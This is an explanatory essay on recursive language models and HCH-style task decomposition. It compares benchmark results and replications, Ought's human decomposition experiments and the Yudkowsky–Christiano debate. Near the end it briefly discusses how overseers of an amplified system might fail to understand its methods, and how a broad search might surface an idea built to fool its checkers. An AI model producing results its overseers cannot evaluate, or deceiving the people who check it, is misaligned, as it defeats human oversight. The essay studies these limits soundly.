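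On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions need facts from a few of 1,000 documents, code alone gets 132 of 150 questions right. Subcalls at depth 1 add five correct answers, and deeper recursion adds one more. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from being able to search documents that don't fit in GPT-5's window. The pattern is similar on CodeQA, where GPT-5 scores 24.0, about what guessing among the four options would achieve. Code alone raises this to 58.0, and subcalls add at most 8 points.

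On OOLONG, where nearly every entry in a long list matters, code without subcalls lowers GPT-5's score. The model scores 44.0 when it reads the list itself and 36.0 at depth 0, where it sees only short printed excerpts. With subcalls it scores 56.0, so the whole gain in this experiment depends on subcalls. OOLONG-Pairs is the only test on which every additional level clearly helps.

Both tests are small, with 50 tasks in OOLONG and 20 queries in OOLONG-Pairs. If the OOLONG runs at depths 0 and 1 were independent, the 95% range for the benefit of subcalls would be about 1 to 39 points. The differences between depths 1, 2 and 3 on OOLONG amount to a single task. An earlier version of the paper reports a score of 56.5 for depth 1. On OOLONG-Pairs, changing one query's result from complete failure to a perfect answer raises the score by 5 points.

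### A second set of runs

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated three of the four tests at depths 0 and 1, using the same models as the original experiment. They were testing a rival method.

| Model and test | Original, no subcalls | Original, subcalls | Repeat, no subcalls | Repeat, subcalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
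| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 45.7 |

In all four comparisons on BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, the effect of subcalls reversed between the original runs and the later ones, from helping to hurting or the other way around. The simplest reading is that one level of subcalls makes little difference on either test and that the measured differences are mostly chance.

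On OOLONG, subcalls helped both models in both sets of runs, by between 2.5 and 20 points. However, GPT-5 scored 50.5 without subcalls in the repeat runs, well above the 44.0 it scored by reading the list directly. The claim that the whole gain on OOLONG requires subcalls therefore depends on one low score from 50 tasks. A safer conclusion is that subcalls help on OOLONG by an uncertain amount.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of an RLM's success. Their own method runs eight attempts at each task and chooses among them. It keeps the attempts that gave the most common answer, then prefers those with short reasoning and high stated confidence. With GPT-5 and no subcalls, this method scored 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, 74.1 on CodeQA and 60.7 on OOLONG. Eight attempts use roughly eight times as many tokens as one, but they run in parallel, so this difference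 largely disappears when Alizadeh and colleagues compare methods by running time.

Even with this method, subcalls raised GPT-5's OOLONG score from 60.7 to 65.5 and Qwen3-Coder's from 45.9 to 51.8. The repeat also left out OOLONG-Pairs and depths beyond 1, so it doesn't test the largest gains in the original experiment.

The two teams also disagree about shorter inputs. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that a GPT-5 RLM consistently beat GPT-5 alone on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues, who used a wider range of tasks, found that RLMs often did worse than the model alone below 131,000 tokens. Subcalls were most useful for questions about code and structured data, and less useful for conversations and ordinary documents, where evidence is harder to find by searching.

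### Subcalls with the prompt inside the window

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also tried subcalls without a stored prompt. They used CodeAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and running code, but reads the whole prompt in its own context window. Together with the RLM results, this gives all four combinations for GPT-5:

| Test and location of prompt | No subcalls | Subcalls |
|---|---|---|
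| OOLONG, in the window | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| OOLONG, in a variable | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, in the window | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, in a variable | 43.9 | 58.0 |

Subcalls add 2.0 points on OOLONG and 3.7 on OOLONG-Pairs when the prompt is in the context window, but 20.0 and 14.1 when it is in a variable. How much of the gain comes from subcalls therefore depends on where the prompt is.

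The likely reason is that a model using CodeAct would have to type out all 3,000 entries again to pass them to subcalls, since its code must contain all the data it needs, according to CodeAct's instructions. An RLM's code can loop over the entries in its variable.

### Coding agents with the text in a file

A coding agent is a program in which a model runs commands and works on files. Some developers have asked whether an RLM does anything these agents don't already do. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1. They first put the text in the model's context and then moved it to a file.

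| Test | Claude Code, text in context | Claude Code, text in a file |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| CodeQA | 12.0 | 62.0 |
| OOLONG | 40.2 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 6.5 |

Moving the text to a file has much the same effect as storing it in a variable, at least for tasks that mostly require search. With the text in a file, the open-source agent OpenCode scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than GPT-5 at any recursion depth. But it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the RLM scored between 43.9 and 76.0.

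Missing subcalls can't explain most of that gap, because an RLM at depth 0 has no subcalls either and still scores 43.9. A more likely cause is that an RLM can return the contents of a variable, however long, whereas a coding agent normally ends by writing a message. If the answer is a list of several thousand pairs, the agent has to write out every pair or stop early.

### Who compared the pairs

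OOLONG-Pairs looks like the best evidence for a tree of nodes, because scores rise with every level of recursion. One of the recorded runs shows which part of the system handled the pairs.

The list in this run was about 32,000 tokens long and contained 787 short questions, each with a date and the ID of the user who asked it. Qwen3-Coder had to list every pair of users who had each asked at least one question about a description, an abstract concept or an abbreviation. The list didn't give each question's category, so a model had to infer it from the question.

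1. Qwen3-Coder printed the first few lines to learn the format.
2. It wrote a loop that sent the lines to subcalls in batches of 100, which takes eight subcalls. Each subcall returned a category for every question in its batch. This took 77 seconds.
3. Ordinary Python code grouped the categories by user and found 131 users who qualified.
4. Two nested loops joined these users into pairs, in about two thousandths of a second.

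With 131 users there are 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. Python handled these pairs, whose number grows with the square of the list's length, and no model call compared any of them. The subcalls did only the work that grows in proportion to the list's length.

All 20 queries allow this shortcut. Ten of them ask for pairs in which both users meet the same condition, as here. The other ten ask for pairs in which one user meets condition P and the other meets condition Q, so a pair (u, v) belongs in the answer if

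(P(u) and Q(v)) or (P(v) and Q(u))

P might be "has asked at least two questions with numerical answers", and Q might be "has asked about a location and about a person". Each condition applies to a single user. Once every question has a category, a program can check every pair without interpreting the text.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab chose these queries so that a model must list the pairs instead of counting them, since a formula can often give the count without looking at pairs. This makes the answer longer but the judgements no harder. A query such as "Which pairs of statements contradict each other?" would be different, because it can't be answered by labelling each statement on its own. For 787 statements, a tree might need 309,291 comparisons, each by a node that reads two statements. That would be a much better test of whether many small nodes can do a task that a single node can't.

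The length of the answer also largely explains why GPT-5 scores 0.1 when it works alone. Its runs cost an average of 16 cents, which buys at most 16,000 output tokens at OpenAI's price of $10 per million. Writing out 8,515 pairs would take several times as many. GPT-5 may have categorized many of the questions correctly and still listed almost none of the pairs. The jump from 0.1 to 43.9 at depth 0 therefore probably comes more from being able to return long answers than from better reading.

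The further rise to 76.0 is better evidence for subcalls, though the labels improved less than the score did. If a run picks out the right users with precision and recall both equal to q, precision and recall for pairs are both about q². A score of 43.9 corresponds to q = 0.66 and a score of 76.0 to q = 0.87. The subcalls seem to have made the labels more accurate, and squaring turned a gain of 21 points in q into a gain of 32 points in the score.

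The recorded run failed. After building its list, Qwen3-Coder tried to return the variable, but the program didn't accept its command. It then checked its work, started again with new subcalls, and repeated the whole process five times. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, the root wrote one itself and got it wrong, although the list was still in the REPL. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that Qwen3-Coder misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of turns in the runs they collected to train a smaller model.

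A run on OOLONG went better but also took a shortcut. Qwen3-Coder had to say which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions. The loop it used for its final count stopped after 1,000 of them. It found the correct answer, but a sample of under a third of the list can be enough for a comparison like this. A question that asked for the exact count would have required all 3,182. OOLONG gives partial credit for such questions, with a score of

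0.75^|y − ŷ|

where y is the true count and ŷ is the model's. An error of one scores 0.75, and an error of ten scores 0.06, even if the count runs into the hundreds.

### What subcalls cost

Subcalls sometimes make a run cheaper. On OOLONG-Pairs, the average cost for GPT-5 fell from 69 cents at depth 0 to 33 cents at depth 1, probably because GPT-5-mini did reading that GPT-5 would otherwise have done at a higher price. On CodeQA, the average fell from 18 cents to 11. On OOLONG, it rose from 37 cents to 43, while GPT-5 alone cost 14 cents.

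On BrowseComp-Plus, subcalls raised the average cost per question from 44 to 99 cents. Across 150 questions, that is about $82 more for five additional correct answers, or roughly $16 each. Claude Code with the text in a file cost $2.03 per question on the same test and $2.99 on OOLONG-Pairs, though the higher price of Opus 4.1 accounts for part of the difference.

The cost of the OOLONG runs at depth 1 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 85 cents, twice the mean. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. These correspond to HCH trees in which somebody keeps asking new questions, and a subcall budget of the kind Ought proposes would cut them off.

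### Qwen3-Coder gets worse with depth

GPT-5's scores mostly rise or stay level as recursion gets deeper. Qwen3-Coder's do not.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

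On CodeQA, the score falls from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3. Even Qwen3-Coder's successful runs contain many more syntax errors than GPT-5's. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the poor results at greater depth to subcalls that also make these errors.

This explains only part of the pattern. The CodeQA score has already dropped by 10 points at depth 1, where subcalls write no code. That drop may well be due to chance, since Alizadeh and colleagues saw a 6-point gain for the same step. The explanation also fits badly with BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rises by 23 points between depths 1 and 2, when errors should start to spread. Perhaps the benefit of letting a subcall search its own slice outweighs the harm from faulty code on that test.

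Averaged over the four tests, Qwen3-Coder scores 43.2 at depth 0 and 41.5 at depth 3. Subcalls changed where the model failed but didn't reduce its failures overall. If HCH depends on nodes that split questions well, we would expect this result from a tree whose nodes often split them badly. Extra levels help a node that splits questions well, but they also give a poor node more chances to go wrong.

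GPT-5 also depends on instructions about how to split a task. On OOLONG, adding examples of earlier RLM runs to the root's instructions greatly improved its results, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first split, but runs that began with a good one did better.

### The reproduction with DeepSeek and Kimi

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested whether RLMs help two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Each combination of model, test and depth had a single run of 20 samples. The OOLONG inputs were 1,024 to 65,536 tokens long, much shorter than in the original experiment.

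| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3.2 both had perfect scores on S-NIAH, the test with one hidden phrase or number, but scored lower when run as RLMs. Kimi K2 also lost more than 26 points on OOLONG. DeepSeek rose from zero to 42.1 on OOLONG with subcalls, but it had scored zero because of formatting. It had found the answers but explained them at length, when the test required a short reply in a fixed form. The increase is therefore not evidence that subcalls helped it reason, and no row of the table clearly shows a benefit.

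Many of the failures have little to do with splitting questions. Kimi K2 sometimes returned the line of code that would have printed its answer, instead of the answer itself. In one OOLONG run at depth 2, DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than twelve minutes on a simple comparison and returned a long step-by-step essay. Better software around the models could prevent some of these failures, and Wang had already changed the program so that it could read Kimi K2's output.

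One failure, on an S-NIAH task, is more informative about HCH. The task asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in a text. At depth 2, DeepSeek v3.2 answered from general knowledge instead of the text. It gave 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are unusually stable. A node that receives a question without the surrounding context may well answer a different question from the one the root intended. Ought's humans could make the same mistake if a subquestion left out too much.

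Subcalls were also slow. DeepSeek's average time on S-NIAH rose from 3.6 seconds when the model ran alone to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Part of this delay probably comes from software that runs subcalls one after another.

With 20 samples, a drop from 100 to 85 is a difference of only three tasks. The overall direction is still plausible, because all of these inputs were short enough for a model to read directly, and dividing a question that one node can already answer adds risk with little benefit.

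### Subagents for every entry

Later experiments give each subcall more tools or no longer have the root write the loops. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a script that starts many further agents. Each has its own context window, can search files and run code, and can start agents of its own, down to three levels by default. Every agent ran on GPT-5, which is closer to HCH than a GPT-5 root with GPT-5-mini below it.

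The evaluation used 199 OOLONG tasks with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The system scored 81.4 with GPT-5 and 89.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison scores, from other researchers, were 59.2 for GPT-5 reading the full text, 64.4 for an RLM and 71.8 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The comparison with Codex is the most informative because both systems can search files and run code. Codex mostly sorted entries with text patterns, much as RLMs do at depth 0, while the new system could have an agent read each entry or group of entries. Lumer and colleagues report a gain of 9.6 points over Codex, with a 95% range from 4.2 to 14.8. That range is too narrow because it treats Codex's score as exact. The RLM score is a weaker comparison because, by their account, the RLM couldn't run code in this setting, and running code is half of what an RLM does.

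Scores still fell on long inputs, even with fresh context windows. With GPT-5, the system averaged at least 86 at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but between 53 and 80 on longer inputs. Questions with numerical answers, where one wrong label can make the answer wrong, had the lowest scores of any common type, at 69.3.

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) took even more control away from the root. In its coding agent, Volt, the model specifies what to ask about each entry and what form the answers should take. The program then makes a separate model call for every entry, checks the form of each reply and retries the ones that fail. The root doesn't have to write the loop, the step where Qwen3-Coder made so many mistakes.

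With Claude Opus 4.6 and OOLONG inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens, Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Opus 4.6 alone averaged about 46 and fell below 20 on the longest inputs. Claude Code was slightly ahead up to 16,000 tokens, and Volt was ahead from 32,000 on. Volt's advantage of 4.5 points over an agent that writes its own loops is modest, and the authors' company makes Volt. The much larger gap between either agent and the model alone suggests that a newer model still benefits from outside help with long lists. The comparison doesn't show how much of that help comes from subcalls, because it didn't include a version without them.

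Another problem with these newer results is that OOLONG's questions come from a public dataset, which Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised. In one Claude Code run, the model reported that it had matched all 3,182 questions to the published labels and gave the exact count for one category. Ehrlich and Blackman excluded tasks in which the model's reasoning showed this, but they had no reasoning to check for Opus 4.6 on its own. A node that already has the labels doesn't need to divide the list, so OOLONG scores will become weaker evidence about subcalls as models learn more of the dataset in training.

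Volt also has a rule against infinite regress. Before a subagent can start another subagent, it must specify which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the program rejects the call and instructs it to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests, even though they set no maximum depth.

### Recent tests in which RLMs lost

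The losses are steepest on tasks that involve applying written rules. *DAR* (2026) compares direct prompting with an RLM that uses the same model for the root and the subcalls and is limited to 10 turns and 50 subcalls.

| Test with GPT-5.1 | Direct prompting | RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.3 | 12.5 |
| SARA-Numeric | 69.2 | 11.4 |
| SARA-Binary | 70.0 | 68.3 |

GPT-5.1 could answer most of the Airline questions in one call, so subcalls could add little. Rules are also hard to divide, since an exception in one section can change what another section means. But this doesn't easily explain why scores collapsed on SARA-Numeric and barely changed on SARA-Binary, where the model only has to choose between fixed answers. A problem with how the RLM produced or returned its answers would better explain the difference. Qwen3-Coder's score on SARA-Binary even rose, from 59.1 with direct prompting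 to 69.7 as an RLM.

Compaction can also beat an RLM when the context window is small. *Context Language Models* (September 2026) reports BrowseComp-Plus results for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, with 32,000 tokens of context. A new context-management method scored highest, at 59.4%. The best established method was a form of compaction, at about 53%, and the RLM scored lower. In the original experiment with GPT-5, the RLM at depth 1 beat compaction, 91.3 to 70.5. A small model may write worse searches, and a root with only 32,000 tokens has far fewer turns to correct them.

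## Three kinds of answer that no single node could reach

The claim that many limited nodes can reach answers that none could reach alone combines three separate claims:

1. **Reading.** The nodes can answer a question about a text too long for any of them to read.
2. **Reasoning.** They can complete a chain of steps too long for any of them to carry out.
3. **Understanding.** They can use or invent an idea too large for any of them to grasp.

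A team of clerks can add up a million receipts without any one clerk seeing them all, because every clerk already knows how to add. They could also keep adding for a century, each starting from the last subtotal, without needing to learn anything new. It is much less clear that clerks who know only addition could invent calculus. The evidence for the reading claim is strong, and the evidence for the reasoning claim is mixed. Hardly anyone has tested the understanding claim, which matters most for HCH.

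### Too long to read

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that GPT-5, run as a recursive language model (RLM), answered about nine in ten BrowseComp-Plus questions on inputs of 6 to 11 million tokens, which don't fit in its context window. Most of that success came from searching the text with code, so the result shows that a node doesn't have to read everything, but gives little evidence of what extra nodes add.

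Small models can learn this too. In one experiment, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model as an RLM to find and reproduce two passages in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model also improved at finding and reproducing eight passages in texts of up to a million tokens, though it never trained on texts that long, probably because similar programs can search short and long texts.

### Too many steps to carry out

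LongCoT-mini is a set of 500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, logic and chess. Each problem links many smaller ones, and solving one often requires the answer to the one before. Models can usually solve the smaller problems separately but make a mistake somewhere along the chain. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 alone and as an RLM at recursion depth 1, each with and without hints on how to divide the work.

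| Solved (%) | Chess | Logic | Chemistry | Computer science | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 36.6 | 53.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 30.0 | 19.1 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 28.6 |
| RLM | 93.0 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| RLM, with hints | 99.0 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM gained almost 12 points overall but lost most of its ability in mathematics and computer science. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab looked through the runs to find out why. In most of the failures, the root tried to solve a step by brute force, with code that ran until it crashed the session. Sometimes the root did divide the problem and make subcalls, but it rarely checked their answers.

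The two researchers then asked Claude Code to study the runs and write advice overnight. The resulting hints tell the root to manage the work and leave the solving to subcalls:

1. Ask one subcall to list the smaller problems, copied word for word, and to note which ones depend on which.
2. Send out every problem whose inputs are already known, all at once. Each subcall sees only its own problem and the earlier answers it needs.
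3. Check each answer before using it, for instance by asking a second subcall the same question in different words.
4. Store checked answers in a table, and repeat until the table is complete.
5. Build the final answer from the table without calculating anything further.

Suppose the answer to the first problem is 12, and the second problem is to count that answer's divisors. The second subcall receives only the number 12 and the question about divisors, without the work that led to 12, and returns 6.

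The checking in step 3 matters a great deal in a long chain. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all 20 steps of a chain right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Suppose the root accepts an answer to a step only when two subcalls agree, and that two wrong answers match one time in ten. If the subcalls' mistakes are independent, an accepted answer is wrong about once in 3,600 times, and the whole chain succeeds more than 99% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit will be smaller.

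LongCoT had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from its own tests, in which RLMs mostly did worse than the model alone. It suggested that RLMs cope poorly when the steps of a problem depend on each other in a complicated pattern. Zhang and Khattab reply that code can describe such a pattern as easily as a list. The improvement with hints supports them, but they helped invent RLMs, and Claude Code wrote the hints after seeing runs on the same 500 problems used in the final test.

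### Code or subcalls

The RLM with hints outscores GPT-5.2 alone by 62 points in chess and 45 in logic, but by only 15 in chemistry and 6 each in mathematics and computer science. If the five subjects count equally, which fits the overall scores, chess and logic supply about 80% of the improvement. A program can also replace reasoning most easily in these two subjects. A short program can follow the pieces through a long series of chess moves or try every combination in a logic puzzle.

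According to Zhang and Khattab, LongCoT had already warned that access to code inflates the chess and logic scores in this way. The pattern was the same in a run with a different model and different RLM software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.2% of the logic problems and 85.0% of the chess problems, but only 6.3% in mathematics and 4.0% in computer science. If the high scores came mostly from subcalls, it would be strange for subcalls to help so much in two subjects and so little in two others.

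The hints complicate this explanation because they forbid the root to write code that solves, simulates or searches, including game trees and logic solvers. The RLM still scored 99.0 in both subjects. If the root followed the hints, the subcalls must have done the reasoning, which would be impressive, since GPT-5.2 alone solved only 36.6% of the chess problems.

However, the software did not enforce the ban. The hints also allow the root to check answers with code, which can contribute a lot to finding a solution. A root that keeps asking for solutions to a puzzle until one passes its test is searching with the help of a program, even if it never writes a solver. Zhang and Khattab published their runs, so someone could count how often the root broke the ban. A run at recursion depth 0 would show what code achieves without subcalls, but neither publication reports one for LongCoT-mini.

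Mathematics is a better subject for testing the effect of subcalls, because brute force mostly failed there. The RLM with hints scored 32.0, compared with 26.0 for GPT-5.2 alone. But the hints alone may account for that gain, since the same model with hints and no RLM scored 37.0, the highest of the four. With about 100 problems per subject, differences of up to 13 points could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show that dividing the work helped in mathematics.

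In the other four subjects, hints made GPT-5.2 worse when it worked alone. Its logic score fell from 53.6 to 19.1. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab explain that the model gets confused when it has to follow the plan in one long stretch of reasoning, without separating the smaller problems. Zhang and Khattab add that they put more effort into these hints than into the RLM's. With hints for both, the RLM is 37 points ahead overall, so having either code or separate contexts clearly matters. Chemistry is the most promising case for separate contexts, at 52.0 against 27.0, though code may also have contributed.

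LongCoT-mini also doesn't quite test whether a tree can reach answers that a single node can't. GPT-5.2 solves more than a third of the problems alone, so many of the chains are within its reach, and it fails on others because it is unreliable. The full benchmark has 2,500 problems and is harder. Weitekamp (2026) reports in *Recursive Coding Agents* that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 15.69% on it as an RLM, while GPT-5.2 scored 9.83% alone.

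A much weaker model overtaking a stronger one is striking, but it raises the same question about code. If each subject has the same number of problems, a program that solved 40% of the logic and chess problems and nothing else would score 16%. The benchmark now ranks models that reason without tools separately from systems that may use code and subcalls.

### Programmers with ten minutes each

Long before RLMs, Ought tested whether people could pass a long piece of reasoning from one to the next. In its Relay experiments, which Ben Goldhaber ran in the autumn of 2018, a programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left. The next programmer got the puzzle, a shared document of notes and any existing code. Ought didn't prescribe how to divide the puzzle because it wanted to see what strategies people would come up with.

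The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need both an insight and a working program. A typical easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. One of these programmers working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

By Ought's count at the time, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems. They spent about 47 hours in total and solved four of the problems.

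The average puzzle got only seven attempts, or 70 minutes of work, and some would have taken a single programmer longer than that. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles got fewer than five attempts. Ought also found that skill varied a lot, and that some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. Nobody solved the same puzzles alone for comparison, so the result can't show how much was lost by dividing the work.

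The individual runs are more informative than the total. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the earlier attempts. The same participant made good progress on a puzzle about prime numbers, because an earlier player had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. That task fit in ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

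The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. A mistake in a single line of code survived to the end. To find it, each new player needed to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. After these experiments, Ought recommended writing tests for the smaller problems, keeping a list of tasks that are ready to start, and spending part of each turn preparing the next person's turn.

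Ought also tried trees of questions, using an app called Mosaic. It ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, about 50 person-hours in total. In most sessions, participants answered SAT reading-comprehension questions and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought expected that participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, it concluded that dividing up thought seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

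In Mosaic, the 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary. Ought became more hopeful about limiting message length instead, for example to 400 characters in and 400 out, which is more like a context-window limit than a time limit.

A capable person could finish any of these tasks alone in an hour or two, using knowledge they already had. The experiments measured what is lost when work is divided among people who mostly understand the subject. None of the programmers had to learn a new branch of mathematics in ten minutes, so the experiments provide evidence about the reasoning claim but hardly any about understanding.

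### Inventing Hessian-free optimization in a day

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky tried to name something that a tree of short-lived people could never do. The people in his example are clever but start out knowing only arithmetic. Each exists for a single day and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

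Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The gradient, a list of first derivatives, gives the slope of the error in each direction. Second derivatives describe how that slope changes, which helps in choosing a good step. But a network with N parameters has N² of them, arranged in a table called the Hessian. For a million parameters, that is a trillion numbers. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing out the table. It uses only the product of the table H with a chosen direction v, which it can estimate from two gradients:

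Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w)) / ε

Here w stands for the current parameters, g for the gradient and ε for a very small number. If another node supplied the two gradients, someone who had learned algebra that afternoon could work out the right-hand side, but they wouldn't know why anyone wanted the result.

Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday comparison that would help. Thinking about acceleration can give a person some feeling for second derivatives, but he thinks no comparison like that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for the person to use it in a design. Even if such a comparison existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

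The Turing-machine proofs show that a large enough tree can carry out any program, so it could in principle run an artificial intelligence that understands calculus, and so produce the right design. He also excludes this case, because only the program would understand the calculus. Each person would be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine".

Yudkowsky thinks this would defeat the purpose of building the system out of trustworthy people. They couldn't tell whether the system was using the method for good or evil, because they wouldn't understand the method or the plans that relied on it. He compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the man couldn't use it to order the food he likes.

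As Yudkowsky understands Christiano's plan, the first agents would be less capable than an average person, which makes the problem harder still. Yudkowsky isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many there were.

Christiano's main reply was that one could "actually run the experiment". Inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, which ruled out the Hessian-free example itself, but he thought researchers could try tasks that seemed to him even harder to divide. He didn't know which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as harder. He saw the dispute as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it with simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions.

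This was a reasonable offer, but it leaves the example unanswered. Christiano didn't describe what any of the one-day people would do or which of them would first think of a derivative.

### A week against ten minutes

In the comments under Yudkowsky's critique, one commenter doubted that a tree could replace a year of work by an outstanding scientist. Another asked whether 100,000 scientists who thought for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist who thought for a year. The first conceded that they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week.

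Ten million people with ten minutes each have enough time in total, about 1.7 million hours, but the commenter argued that everybody first has to catch up on what earlier people have learned. If that takes a day or two, a person with a week can still add something, while a person with ten minutes can't finish catching up.

Let N be the number of people, T the time each one has, and L the time it takes to learn what the others already know. The time left for new work is then

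N × (T − L) if T is greater than L, and zero otherwise

With a five-day week and two days of catching up, each scientist has three days left. If each scientist has only ten minutes, none of them finishes catching up, so the total is zero for any N. The Relay participant who spent a whole turn reading notes was in this position.

Good summaries can reduce L, as textbooks do for students. The other commenter suggested a more radical way around the limit: dividing the knowledge itself. For example, a theory might be the only one that meets conditions A and B. One person could know everything about A, another everything about B, and a third could reason about "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing either condition in detail. L would then be the time needed to learn one part. Software engineers do something similar when they use a library without reading its code.

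It is less clear whether this works for invention. An engineer can rely on a library because someone who understood the whole problem chose where to divide it. People who don't yet have the concept of a derivative have no obvious way of knowing how to divide it among themselves.

### Ideas that arrive all at once

A tree might find an idea that nobody can reach step by step by having many people try for it. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on the right idea in a day. If a million people try, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will find it. Others still have to recognise the right idea among a million suggestions, but checking is often easier than inventing. The commenter who proposed dividing knowledge also raised this possibility, but warned that a search through so many suggestions may turn up a wrong one that is very good at fooling the people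 who check it.

Alex Zhu considers a harder case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was known for results that seemed to come to him from nowhere. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find that house's number and n.

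The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, since the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. A tree could easily check this by having one node add the numbers on the left and another add those on the right. It could also find the answer by trying all 451 possible streets. But Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

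Zhu thinks that reasoning divided into explicit verbal steps can verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. He sees no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions behind them. Christiano needs more than verification, because he hopes HCH can know whatever an AI it oversees knows, even if that AI reasons as Ramanujan did. A commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how such an AI finds its results and then copy the method, which could take far more effort than the AI needed.

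Ramanujan is an extreme example, since most mathematicians can say something about why they tried an approach, and a tree could use that. But his intuition also came from years of absorption in mathematics, which a short time limit rules out.

### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano has guessed that a tree of people ten levels deep, with each person given a day and ten questions, could get from no calculus to general relativity with the help of pointers.

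That tree has plenty of labour, since its 1.1 billion people would think for a combined total of about 3 million years. Far fewer mathematicians and physicists took 231 years to get from Leibniz's first paper on calculus in 1684 to Einstein's general relativity in 1915.

Nobody in the tree has more than a day, which cousin_it thought was too short even to become fluent in calculus. In the formula above, T is one day and L is probably several months, so adding levels makes no difference unless the tree can divide the knowledge into parts that take less than a day to learn.

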